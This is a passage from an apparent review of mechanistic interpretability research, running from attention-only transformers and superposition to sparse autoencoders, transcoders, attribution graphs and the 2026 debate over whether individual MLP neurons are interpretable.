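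On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network that has the sine and cosine of each angle can get those of the sum from

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

Here the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, the cosine of 60°. The network can then score each possible answer c by cos(a + b − c), which is highest for the correct answer.

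These formulas multiply a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other. With attention patterns held fixed, heads can only add such quantities, but neurons can approximate their product by applying a nonlinear function to a sum. An attention-only model might still manage the task, since a head multiplies a value from one token by a weight that can depend on another, but studying it could not have shown researchers how neurons approximate products.

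Some MLP neurons may also erase information. Elhage and colleagues had noticed neurons in large models whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so that they remove from the residual stream what they read there. Researchers could have found this kind of erasure in an attention-only model, because some attention heads seemed to do it too.

### Building a neuron from an attention head

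Huben and Morris (2023) proved in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that dropping MLP layers need not make a transformer fundamentally weaker. They showed how to convert an MLP layer into attention heads, one for each neuron, if the activation function is of a certain type.

The simplest such function is the SiLU, x · σ(x), where σ(x) = eˣ / (eˣ + 1). An attention head can compute it if the head can attend only to the current token and to an extra "bias" token. If the head's score is x for the current token and 0 for the bias token, softmax gives the current token a weight of eˣ / (eˣ + 1), which is σ(x). If the tokens' values are also x and 0, the head outputs σ(x) · x. For x = 2 the output is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, and for x = −2 it is 0.12 × (−2) = −0.24. Many language models use a slightly different function, the GeLU, which a head can closely approximate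 as x · σ(1.7x) by using a score of 1.7x instead of x.

The smallest GPT-2 would need 36,864 of these heads, 256 for every head it has now. Each would have a single internal dimension and would never attend to another word, so findings about the much larger heads in Anthropic's attention-only models don't apply to this construction.

The conversion also doesn't make the neurons easier to understand. Freezing the attention patterns would turn the converted model into a sum of separate routes, but only by fixing each neuron's activation, which is what we want to explain. In a one-layer model, the QK circuit gives a table of tokens that explains why a head attends where it does. A converted neuron's activation still depends on x, the same unexplained quantity as before.

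### More features than dimensions

Most neurons were hard to explain because they were polysemantic. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The vision researchers had already suggested a reason, the superposition hypothesis. A model may be able to represent far more features than it has neurons or dimensions by using overlapping directions, one for each feature. This works only if few features are active at once.

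Suppose that a model has to store three features in two dimensions. It can point them 120 degrees apart:

feature 1 = (1, 0), feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87), feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The model reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two, so if only feature 1 is active, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, the function max(0, x), turns the two negative readings into zeros, so the output matches the original features exactly.

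Errors appear when two features are active together:

| Active features | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, and 2 at strength 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the third row the weaker feature vanishes, and in the last row all three cancel out. This matters less the rarer the features are. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, 57% of them do.

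If language models store features this way, looking at one neuron at a time cannot work, because each neuron takes part in many features, each of which is spread over many neurons.

### Softmax linear units

Anthropic's researchers first tried to change the model. In June 2022, *Softmax Linear Units* proposed a new activation function, SoLU, to push each feature onto a neuron of its own:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

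An ordinary activation function treats each neuron separately, but the softmax in SoLU reduces a neuron's output when others in the layer are active. For example, the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU leaves the first at about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) but cuts the second to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A signal therefore stays stronger if the model puts it on one neuron instead of spreading it over several.

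On its own, the activation function made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation step after it removed the performance loss.

The researchers then trained ordinary and SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Some of the paper's authors looked at 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons counted as interpretable from about 35% to about 60%.

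At 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons per model, the difference is about five neurons, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggested that neurons in the largest model might represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. They also concluded that ideas that work on small models may not work on large ones.

SoLU gave the team a first general picture of MLP layers. Early neurons often combined tokens into words, for instance by responding to "ing" in "Trending", or distinguished between the German, Dutch and Afrikaans words "die". The team had made almost no progress on early neurons in ordinary models. One neuron in the middle layers responded to numbers only when they were counts of people. Late neurons turned words back into tokens. For example, one responded to "n" and predicted "app" as the next part of "nappies".

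However, the normalisation step that restored performance seems to have allowed superposition to return. It rescales the whole vector, so a spread-out signal that SoLU has shrunk can become large again. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After normalisation, many more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word. The test was informal and not blinded, but the result fits the theory. The researchers concluded that SoLU might make some features easier to see while hiding others. They also later lost confidence in their measure, because a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about what it does the rest of the time.

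By October 2023, Bricken and colleagues had given up on eliminating polysemantic neurons by changing the model's architecture. They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explained this with an example in which a single neuron is either on or off and there are four equally likely features, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing overlaps.

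Changing the architecture can also make the layer's mathematics easier to analyse. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* studies layers that multiply two linear functions of the input and have no other nonlinearity. In the "Michael Jordan" example, a neuron in such a layer could compute m × j, which is also 1 only for the full name. Researchers can write out the whole layer in terms of pairs of inputs and analyse the weights directly. But this requires training a model with bilinear layers, and doesn't explain existing models built without them.

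### Toy Models of Superposition

The SoLU results were only circumstantial evidence that superposition occurs. Three months later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in networks so simple that they knew every feature in advance. The networks had no attention and processed no language. They compressed a list of made-up features into fewer dimensions and tried to recover it:

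x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

A network with 20 features and 5 dimensions learned only the five most important features when features were usually active. When they were rarer, it stored more than five by overlapping them. This never happened without the ReLU, because a linear model always loses more from interference than it gains from an extra feature.

The features often formed regular shapes, including the triangle above, pairs pointing in opposite directions, pentagons and tetrahedra. To measure how much of a dimension a feature has, the researchers divided its squared length by the sum of all features' squared projections onto its direction. For each feature in the triangle, this is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension. As they varied how rare or how important a feature was, it switched abruptly between not being represented, sharing dimensions with other features, and having a dimension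 of its own.

Networks could also compute with overlapping features. The absolute value of a number takes two ReLU neurons, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can compute it exactly for 20 features. Given 100 sufficiently rare features, a network with 40 neurons computed it for more than 40 of them, with some errors. Many of its neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to one or two others. Such a neuron looks interpretable to anyone who checks only its strongest activations, which is how the evaluators had judged SoLU.

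Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. But the experiment showed only that superposition can happen when features are rare, and its designers had made them rare. They thought superposition probably occurs in real models too, but were much less sure that the geometry would carry over. The 2026 paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* has since reopened the question of how poorly individual neurons work as units of analysis.

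### A dictionary for 512 neurons

If a trained model does use superposition, researchers can try to recover the features afterwards. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues did this for a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". The 2021 method no longer worked once a single small MLP layer was added to the 2021 one-layer model.

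They trained a sparse autoencoder on the neurons' activations. If x is the list of 512 activations at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i

Each d_i is a direction that stands for a feature, and f_i, which is never negative, is how active the feature is. Training minimises

‖x − approximation‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each token with only a few features. There can be many more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and mostly studied one with 4,096 features.

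One of its features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in that script, but they make up 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so looking at individual neurons would not have revealed this feature. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with this one's.

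Bricken and colleagues had picked that feature because it was easy to check. To see whether it was typical, one of them scored a sample of features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which, looking at weak activations as well as strong ones. The median feature scored 12, where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that he could not form a hypothesis about it. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude used descriptions of features and neurons to guess which tokens each one promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

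The researchers also replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's approximation. With 4,096 features, this raised the loss 21% as much as deleting the layer would, so the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to reducing the loss. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. These figures include features that nobody has interpreted, and each further percentage point probably takes many more features than the last.

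Another problem was that 168 of the 4,096 features were never active on 100 million examples, and 292 almost never were. It was also unclear how many features the model has. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, and the next had three. One of those responded to encoded text that would decode into readable characters, which nobody had expected. A larger dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. When Neel Nanda repeated the work on another one-layer model, many features made sense, but more than half were very rarely active, and almost all of those detected the same direction, which he could not interpret.

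Features in the toy networks had spread out evenly to avoid interference, but in the one-layer language model, features with similar effects clustered together. Bricken and colleagues concluded that their earlier picture had missed something crucial.

The autoencoder met only half of the need described in the 2021 appendix. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the logits is easy to read, as Bricken and colleagues did with path expansion, but its causes are still hard to trace. Nanda found that 92% of the features in his dictionary were spread over many neurons, each with its own activation function, so the expansion from tokens to a feature still stops at those functions. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda later built a different kind of dictionary to get around this problem.

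### Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues expected scaling up to be mainly an engineering problem, though one that would take a lot of computing power. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as large would need an autoencoder with about 20 billion parameters. By then, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) had provided some evidence from a larger model by independently applying the method to one with six layers.

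Eight months later, in May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. The dictionaries had up to 34 million features, about 260 times as many as the largest one for the one-layer model. Some features, such as one for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise, were far more abstract than anything a one-layer model could be expected to have. Many features responded to the same concept in different languages and in images, and amplifying a feature changed the model's behaviour in line with its concept. Dead features remained a problem and became more common as the dictionaries grew.

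This was a striking success for a method developed on a model with 512 neurons. But Templeton and colleagues applied it to the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because the residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer. The residual stream contains what the earlier attention and MLP layers wrote to it, so a dictionary for it lists what the model represents at that point but doesn't explain how any MLP layer computed it.

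### Small models, but not attention-only ones

Starting small worked for MLP layers too. Researchers knew which features the toy networks contained, so they could test an autoencoder against them, and Bricken and colleagues wrote that this was crucial to their early progress. The one-layer model let them train many dictionaries with little compute and check each feature against its effect on the logits. Researchers were still using toy models in 2025, when *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, by Olah, Turner and Conerly, studied the spurious connections that superposition creates, which they consider a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general and not just on one example.

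None of this depended much on attention-only models. The autoencoder did not build on induction heads or skip-trigrams, and path expansion helped only with reading the output. Other researchers had applied a similar dictionary method to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, although they looked for fewer features than dimensions. A team that had never studied an attention-only model could have trained a one-layer transformer with an MLP in 2021 and encountered superposition immediately.

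The team also worked on the harder part, the MLP layers, during those two years. It had tried to interpret MLP neurons before it published on attention, and failed. It published the SoLU paper six months after the first attention-only paper, and the toy models paper three months after that. The one-layer dictionary followed 13 months later, and the researchers say they spent a significant part of that time on architectures that didn't work.

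The larger problem was that attention-only models made transformers look easier to understand than they are. Attention-only models could be rewritten in terms of tokens, which suggested that one might understand a model by multiplying out its weights. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads in ordinary models are polysemantic too, so even researchers studying attention would eventually have needed a theory of features. A one-layer model with an MLP would have made that need clear from the start, but in 2021 nobody on the team could have said much about what such a model computed.

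## MLP layers traced and attention patterns left unexplained, 2025 and 2026

Bricken and colleagues could not trace what caused the features in their 2023 dictionary. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda avoided this problem by using transcoders. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. Each feature applies an activation function to a single weighted sum of the residual stream, as a neuron does. If the features are interpretable, they can substitute for the readable neurons that Elhage and colleagues lacked in 2021.

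*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used a similar approach to trace circuits in GPT-2 small, including those for induction and for choosing between the names Mary and John. Anthropic's researchers applied it to larger models in March 2025. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed their version on an 18-layer research model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

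### Replacing the MLP layers

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activities of that layer's features are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc x_ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. The reconstructed output of the MLP at layer ℓ adds up the contributions of features from that layer and all earlier ones:

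ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) W_dec^(k→ℓ) a_k

Training penalises errors in this reconstruction and, as with a sparse autoencoder, too much feature activity. Letting features write to several layers shortens the explanations, because one feature can do what might otherwise take a chain of similar ones.

The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. When the 10-million-feature transcoder replaced the research model's MLP layers, the top prediction matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers kept only those on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Even so, the replacement disagreed with the original too often to be a good basis for explaining it.

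Ameisen and colleagues built a corrected version for each prompt they studied. They recorded the transcoder's errors on that prompt and added them back in, and they held the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation at their recorded values. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. To test whether they do, the researchers pushed the model's activations in a feature's direction. Other features and the output mostly responded as expected.

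### Completing an invented acronym

One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The researchers drew what they call an attribution graph, with nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the possible outputs. Each edge shows how much one node adds to another's input. With attention frozen, this amount is the first node's activity multiplied by a fixed weight, which is the sum over all paths between the two nodes through the residual stream and the attention heads' OV circuits.

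Suppose a "Digital" feature has an activity of 5, and a head at the end of the prompt gives 0.6 of its attention to the token "Digital". If the head's OV circuit turns each unit of that feature into 0.4 units of input to a "say D" feature, the edge between the two features has a weight of 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the other edges into "say D" add up to 0.8, its total input is 2.0, and it will be active at 2.0 if its threshold is lower.

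In the published graph, the three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym. These activate features that promote "DAG". The features for each word also raise the logit of "DAG" directly, through attention heads alone. Features that are active inside an acronym, and inside one that starts with N, also contribute.

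"National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, which their method does not explain. The graph shows that heads carried information from "Digital" to the end of the prompt, but not why they attended to "Digital".

### The 2021 algebra with a different gap

An attribution graph is a form of path expansion with features in place of tokens, except that each path stops at a feature's activation function and a new one starts there. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as essentially the extension to MLP layers that the 2021 paper discussed.

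Elhage and colleagues studied models without MLP layers, and could read from the QK circuit why a head attended where it did. An attribution graph includes what the MLP layers compute but treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it uses the OV circuits and leaves out the QK circuits.

A graph is also less general than the tables for a one-layer model, because it describes one prompt and the tables apply to any text. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the weights between features without choosing a prompt. Interference between features often made these weights harder to interpret than a graph, but the researchers used them to explain how the model adds small numbers.

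Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, with about a hundred features active at each token. The researchers typically removed nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduced the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges still remained, so a diagram as simple as the one for "DAG" shows groups of similar features.

Knowledge Atlas, a collection of research notes, reports that the method succeeds on about 25% of prompts. At that rate it is useful for finding interesting mechanisms, since a researcher can move on to another prompt when it fails, but much less useful for explaining one particular failure.

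A readable feature can also have a misleading description. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example from May 2026, when the company's researchers were still using cross-layer transcoders. They asked a model the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature fed into features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer to a question about the hex value of green.

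The researchers made ten groups of such lookalikes and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature most. Adding the tokens each feature promoted and the later features it influenced improved the score to 0.355. The groups were difficult by design, but the result is a reason to intervene on a feature before trusting its label.

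### Why a head attends to "Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the sort of prediction an induction head makes. The original attribution graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which showed that the model attended to that word but not why.

Four months after the first graphs, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, went back to the QK circuit. They wrote the vectors on either side of W_QK as sums of features, which turns a head's attention score into a sum over pairs of features:

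score = Σ_i Σ_j q_i k_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here q_i and u_i are the activity and direction of feature i at the current position, and k_j and v_j are the activity and direction of feature j at the source. Elhage and colleagues had multiplied out scores in the same way, using token embeddings and the outputs of earlier heads instead of features. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, and researchers look at the largest. They also compute how much of each edge in the graph passed through each head.

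Kamath and colleagues found that the model completed the "Aunt Sally" prompt in two steps, as in the circuit from 2021. Some heads carried information from "Aunt" to the first "Sally", producing a feature there for "the last token was Aunt". Other heads then attended from the final "Aunt" to "Sally" and copied the name.

The mechanism that directed these heads' attention was less like the 2021 circuit. At the first step, features for first names matched features for titles that come before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." At the second, the heads attended more strongly to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Neither pattern requires an exact match with an earlier token, so the two might not have been enough to pick out Sally if Haiku's text had also mentioned an Uncle Bob.

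The result for a second prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue", looked more like the 2021 circuit. At the last "Mary", where the model has to predict "Sue", a "Mary" feature matched a feature at the earlier "Sue" for "the token after Mary". This match is the 2021 circuit's K-composition term, written with features. But the match between names of aunts and uncles contributed separately to the attention score, as did a general bias towards names.

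To test the first explanation, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-and-uncle feature at "Sally" in the heads that carried most of the information from that name, about 3–10% of all heads. They suppressed it only where those heads used it to decide where to attend. Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads for this effect. They suspect that later heads compensate when their attention isn't frozen, much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

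Researchers can therefore give a causal explanation of a case of induction in a production model, and the outline of that explanation comes from a two-layer model. The explanation is incomplete because Kamath and colleagues ignored the effect of position, which they expect to matter when several people with titles appear in a text. They also used a natural phrase, in which the meanings of words such as "aunt" and "uncle" can help the heads in a way that repeated random tokens would not.

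### When the choice of head is the computation

Attention can matter even more than in the "Sally" example. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. The important information came from fairly similar features at "banana" for both questions, but different heads carried it for each.

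One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they clashed. The first set's OV circuits produced features for plausible statements, and the second set's produced features for inconsistent ones. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in these heads' queries turned "Yes" into "No". The same heads seemed to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. A graph with frozen attention could not have explained either answer, because the comparison happens in the QK circuit.

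Elhage and colleagues had used eigenvalues to identify copying and induction. Here, the eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive for the heads that detect agreement and mostly negative for those that detect a clash. This test needs no dictionary of features, so it is one of the few parts of the 2021 toolkit that researchers could use almost unchanged on a commercial model.

### What it costs to include attention

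Transcoders make it hard to work out which attention heads carried an edge. The number of sequences of heads that can carry information between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, as it did when researchers applied path expansion to GPT-2. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then spans one layer, so it can pass only through individual heads, not sequences of them.

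The researchers gave up part of what transcoders had achieved for MLP layers in order to explain attention. The steps through MLP layers are no longer linear, so the researchers have to approximate each layer by its response to small changes around the current input. That approximation may not hold for another prompt.

They had also tried multi-token transcoders, which replace the attention layer. Each feature moves between positions through a weighted combination of heads. This would suit a model in which several heads share one function, so that no single head is the right thing to study. But reconstruction errors accumulated from layer to layer, and unexplained error nodes dominated the graphs.

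Competition between tokens, which Shlegeris had pointed out in one-layer models, also remains a problem. The method explains each position's score separately, but a head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the score of another name. Kamath and colleagues could see such effects if they looked for them, but had no automatic way to find the important ones.

### Cammarata's case against superposition

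Researchers need transcoders only if a model's own neurons are too hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues noted in 2025 that ordinary MLP neurons could replace transcoder features in their method and still give useful results. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues repeated one of Anthropic's case studies with neurons and got similar results. They acknowledged that neurons tend to be harder to interpret than dictionary features, but using neurons doesn't require training a second network.

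In October 2026, Cammarata went much further, arguing that the original evidence for superposition had been misread. The best-known example came from InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found that circuit in 2019 and thought it stored the car feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no second published example.

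Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with now-common architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99–100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally interpretable, with neurons in the smaller ones covering broader categories. For example, one neuron in a small network might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network would have a neuron for each kind.

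This is good evidence that a vision model of that size can be readable. It is weaker evidence about existing models, since a network with the original architecture still has messy deep layers after retraining. Cammarata thinks these layers are messy because neurons come to detect things related to what they already detect. In one language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might reasonably call its inputs unrelated.

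Neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B can have positive or negative activations, and each sign counts as a "pole" of the neuron. From preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

That second choice makes the claim hard to test. According to a news article, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both. This improves on calling the neuron polysemantic if V shapes also excite it when there is no cat or car. That condition needs checking because a determined researcher could find something in common between almost any two things.

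The same article reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, whose team could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata may both be right, because knowing what excites 90% of the neurons is a much lower standard than knowing how a model combines them to produce an answer.

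### Goodfire's measurements and the replies

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published Goodfire's measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. From a loss of 2, for example, that would be a rise of 0.058, which corresponds to a drop of about 6% in the typical probability of the correct token.

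Most neurons had a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text, a lenient test. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that the best possible substitute could have undone.

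The figure of 7.8% came from a single model and left out an expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, included that expert and got about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together brought the requirement down to 12%. inneratom-ai also tested 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. These are the results for families of ordinary models without separate experts:

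| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. A complete explanation of one prediction would therefore involve far more neurons in the larger model, even if each was easy to interpret. By comparison, Anthropic's transcoder for its 18-layer model had about a hundred active features per token. With that transcoder in place, however, the model matched only half of the original's predictions on the test prompts.

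The choice of text matters too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked what documents Goodfire had used and suggested trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on the unexpected behaviour that safety researchers care most about. Patterns learned from the prompt are especially relevant to induction, which researchers had identified most clearly on sequences that never occur in ordinary text.

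Other work from the same month supports parts of Goodfire's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promoted "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and a question about the Gospels (John, the writer of the fourth Gospel). Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

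Their second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested neurons for safety work. Single neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, Anthropic's 2022 toy models may have been a fair picture of the residual stream but a misleading one of the neurons. Even without superposition in the neurons, researchers would still need a way to separate the features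 that attention heads read from the residual stream.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* described talks about a possible purchase of the company, which Anthropic has backed. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest makes outside tests more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong. inneratom-ai has announced such a test of the 90% figure.

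### Small models as the harder case

If Cammarata is right, researchers may have judged MLP neurons from unusually difficult examples. The typical neuron in the one-layer language model of 2023 seemed uninterpretable, while most neurons in Qwen3-32B appear to have one main function. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and modern models. The one-layer model may have been hard to interpret because it was small, but that is an inference beyond Cammarata's explanation.

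This makes some sense, because the one-layer model had so few neurons that each had to be useful in many situations. Unlike a broad category of cars, a broad category of text may have no obvious name, so a neuron that detects one could easily look polysemantic. A larger model can dedicate a neuron to something as specific as the *Titanic*.

However, the evidence that size itself was the problem is weak. Cammarata's own vision models were readable across a 300-fold range of sizes, which suggests that architecture was the cause. In Anthropic's 2022 ratings, neurons in an ordinary 64-layer language model were also about as hard to interpret as those in smaller models, so a larger model would not have helped with the tools of the time. Researchers could test whether size mattered by giving the one-layer model of 2023 and a large model of the same period to the agents that described Qwen's neurons.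 If both models are readable, the difficulty came from the earlier tools. If only the large one is, starting small made the MLP layers look harder to interpret than they are.

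## Criticism of toy models and the laboratories' change of aim

Seven months after Anthropic's researchers published their work on attention-only models, Räuker, Ho and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works on neural networks in *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) and called interpretability research largely unproductive. Stephen Casper of MIT, a co-author, took the criticism further in his 2023 series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. They were criticising toy problems in general, and some of their complaints fit attention-only models much better than others do.

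### Easy problems, chosen by hand

Räuker and colleagues objected that researchers often test their methods on small networks with simple tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits. Such networks have little practical use, and a simpler model that is readable from the start can sometimes replace them. A method that works on a small network may also fail on a larger one. Capsule networks, which use a group of neurons for each feature, did very well on handwritten digits, but by 2022 nobody had made them competitive on tasks much harder than classifying a standard set of small photographs.

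Researchers could run one method from the attention-only work, the behavioural test for induction heads, on a model with 66 billion parameters. Another, path expansion, is impractical even for the smallest GPT-2, which has far too many paths for anyone to check.

Räuker and colleagues also accused the field of cherry-picking. If researchers publish only the circuits that were easy to explain, readers will overestimate the method, and the field may come to favour methods that can explain only simple computations. They wanted researchers to pick neurons or tasks at random, or deliberately pick hard ones, and to admit when a method worked only in some cases.

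The one-layer results hold up fairly well against this criticism, because Elhage and colleagues tested all 12 heads for copying and path expansion covers every route through the model. The two-layer results are more vulnerable to it. The team had picked that model because it seemed simple, and Redwood's researchers later found that the simple account of such models leaves a lot out. Olsson and colleagues also hand-picked the three versatile induction heads they presented from their largest model.

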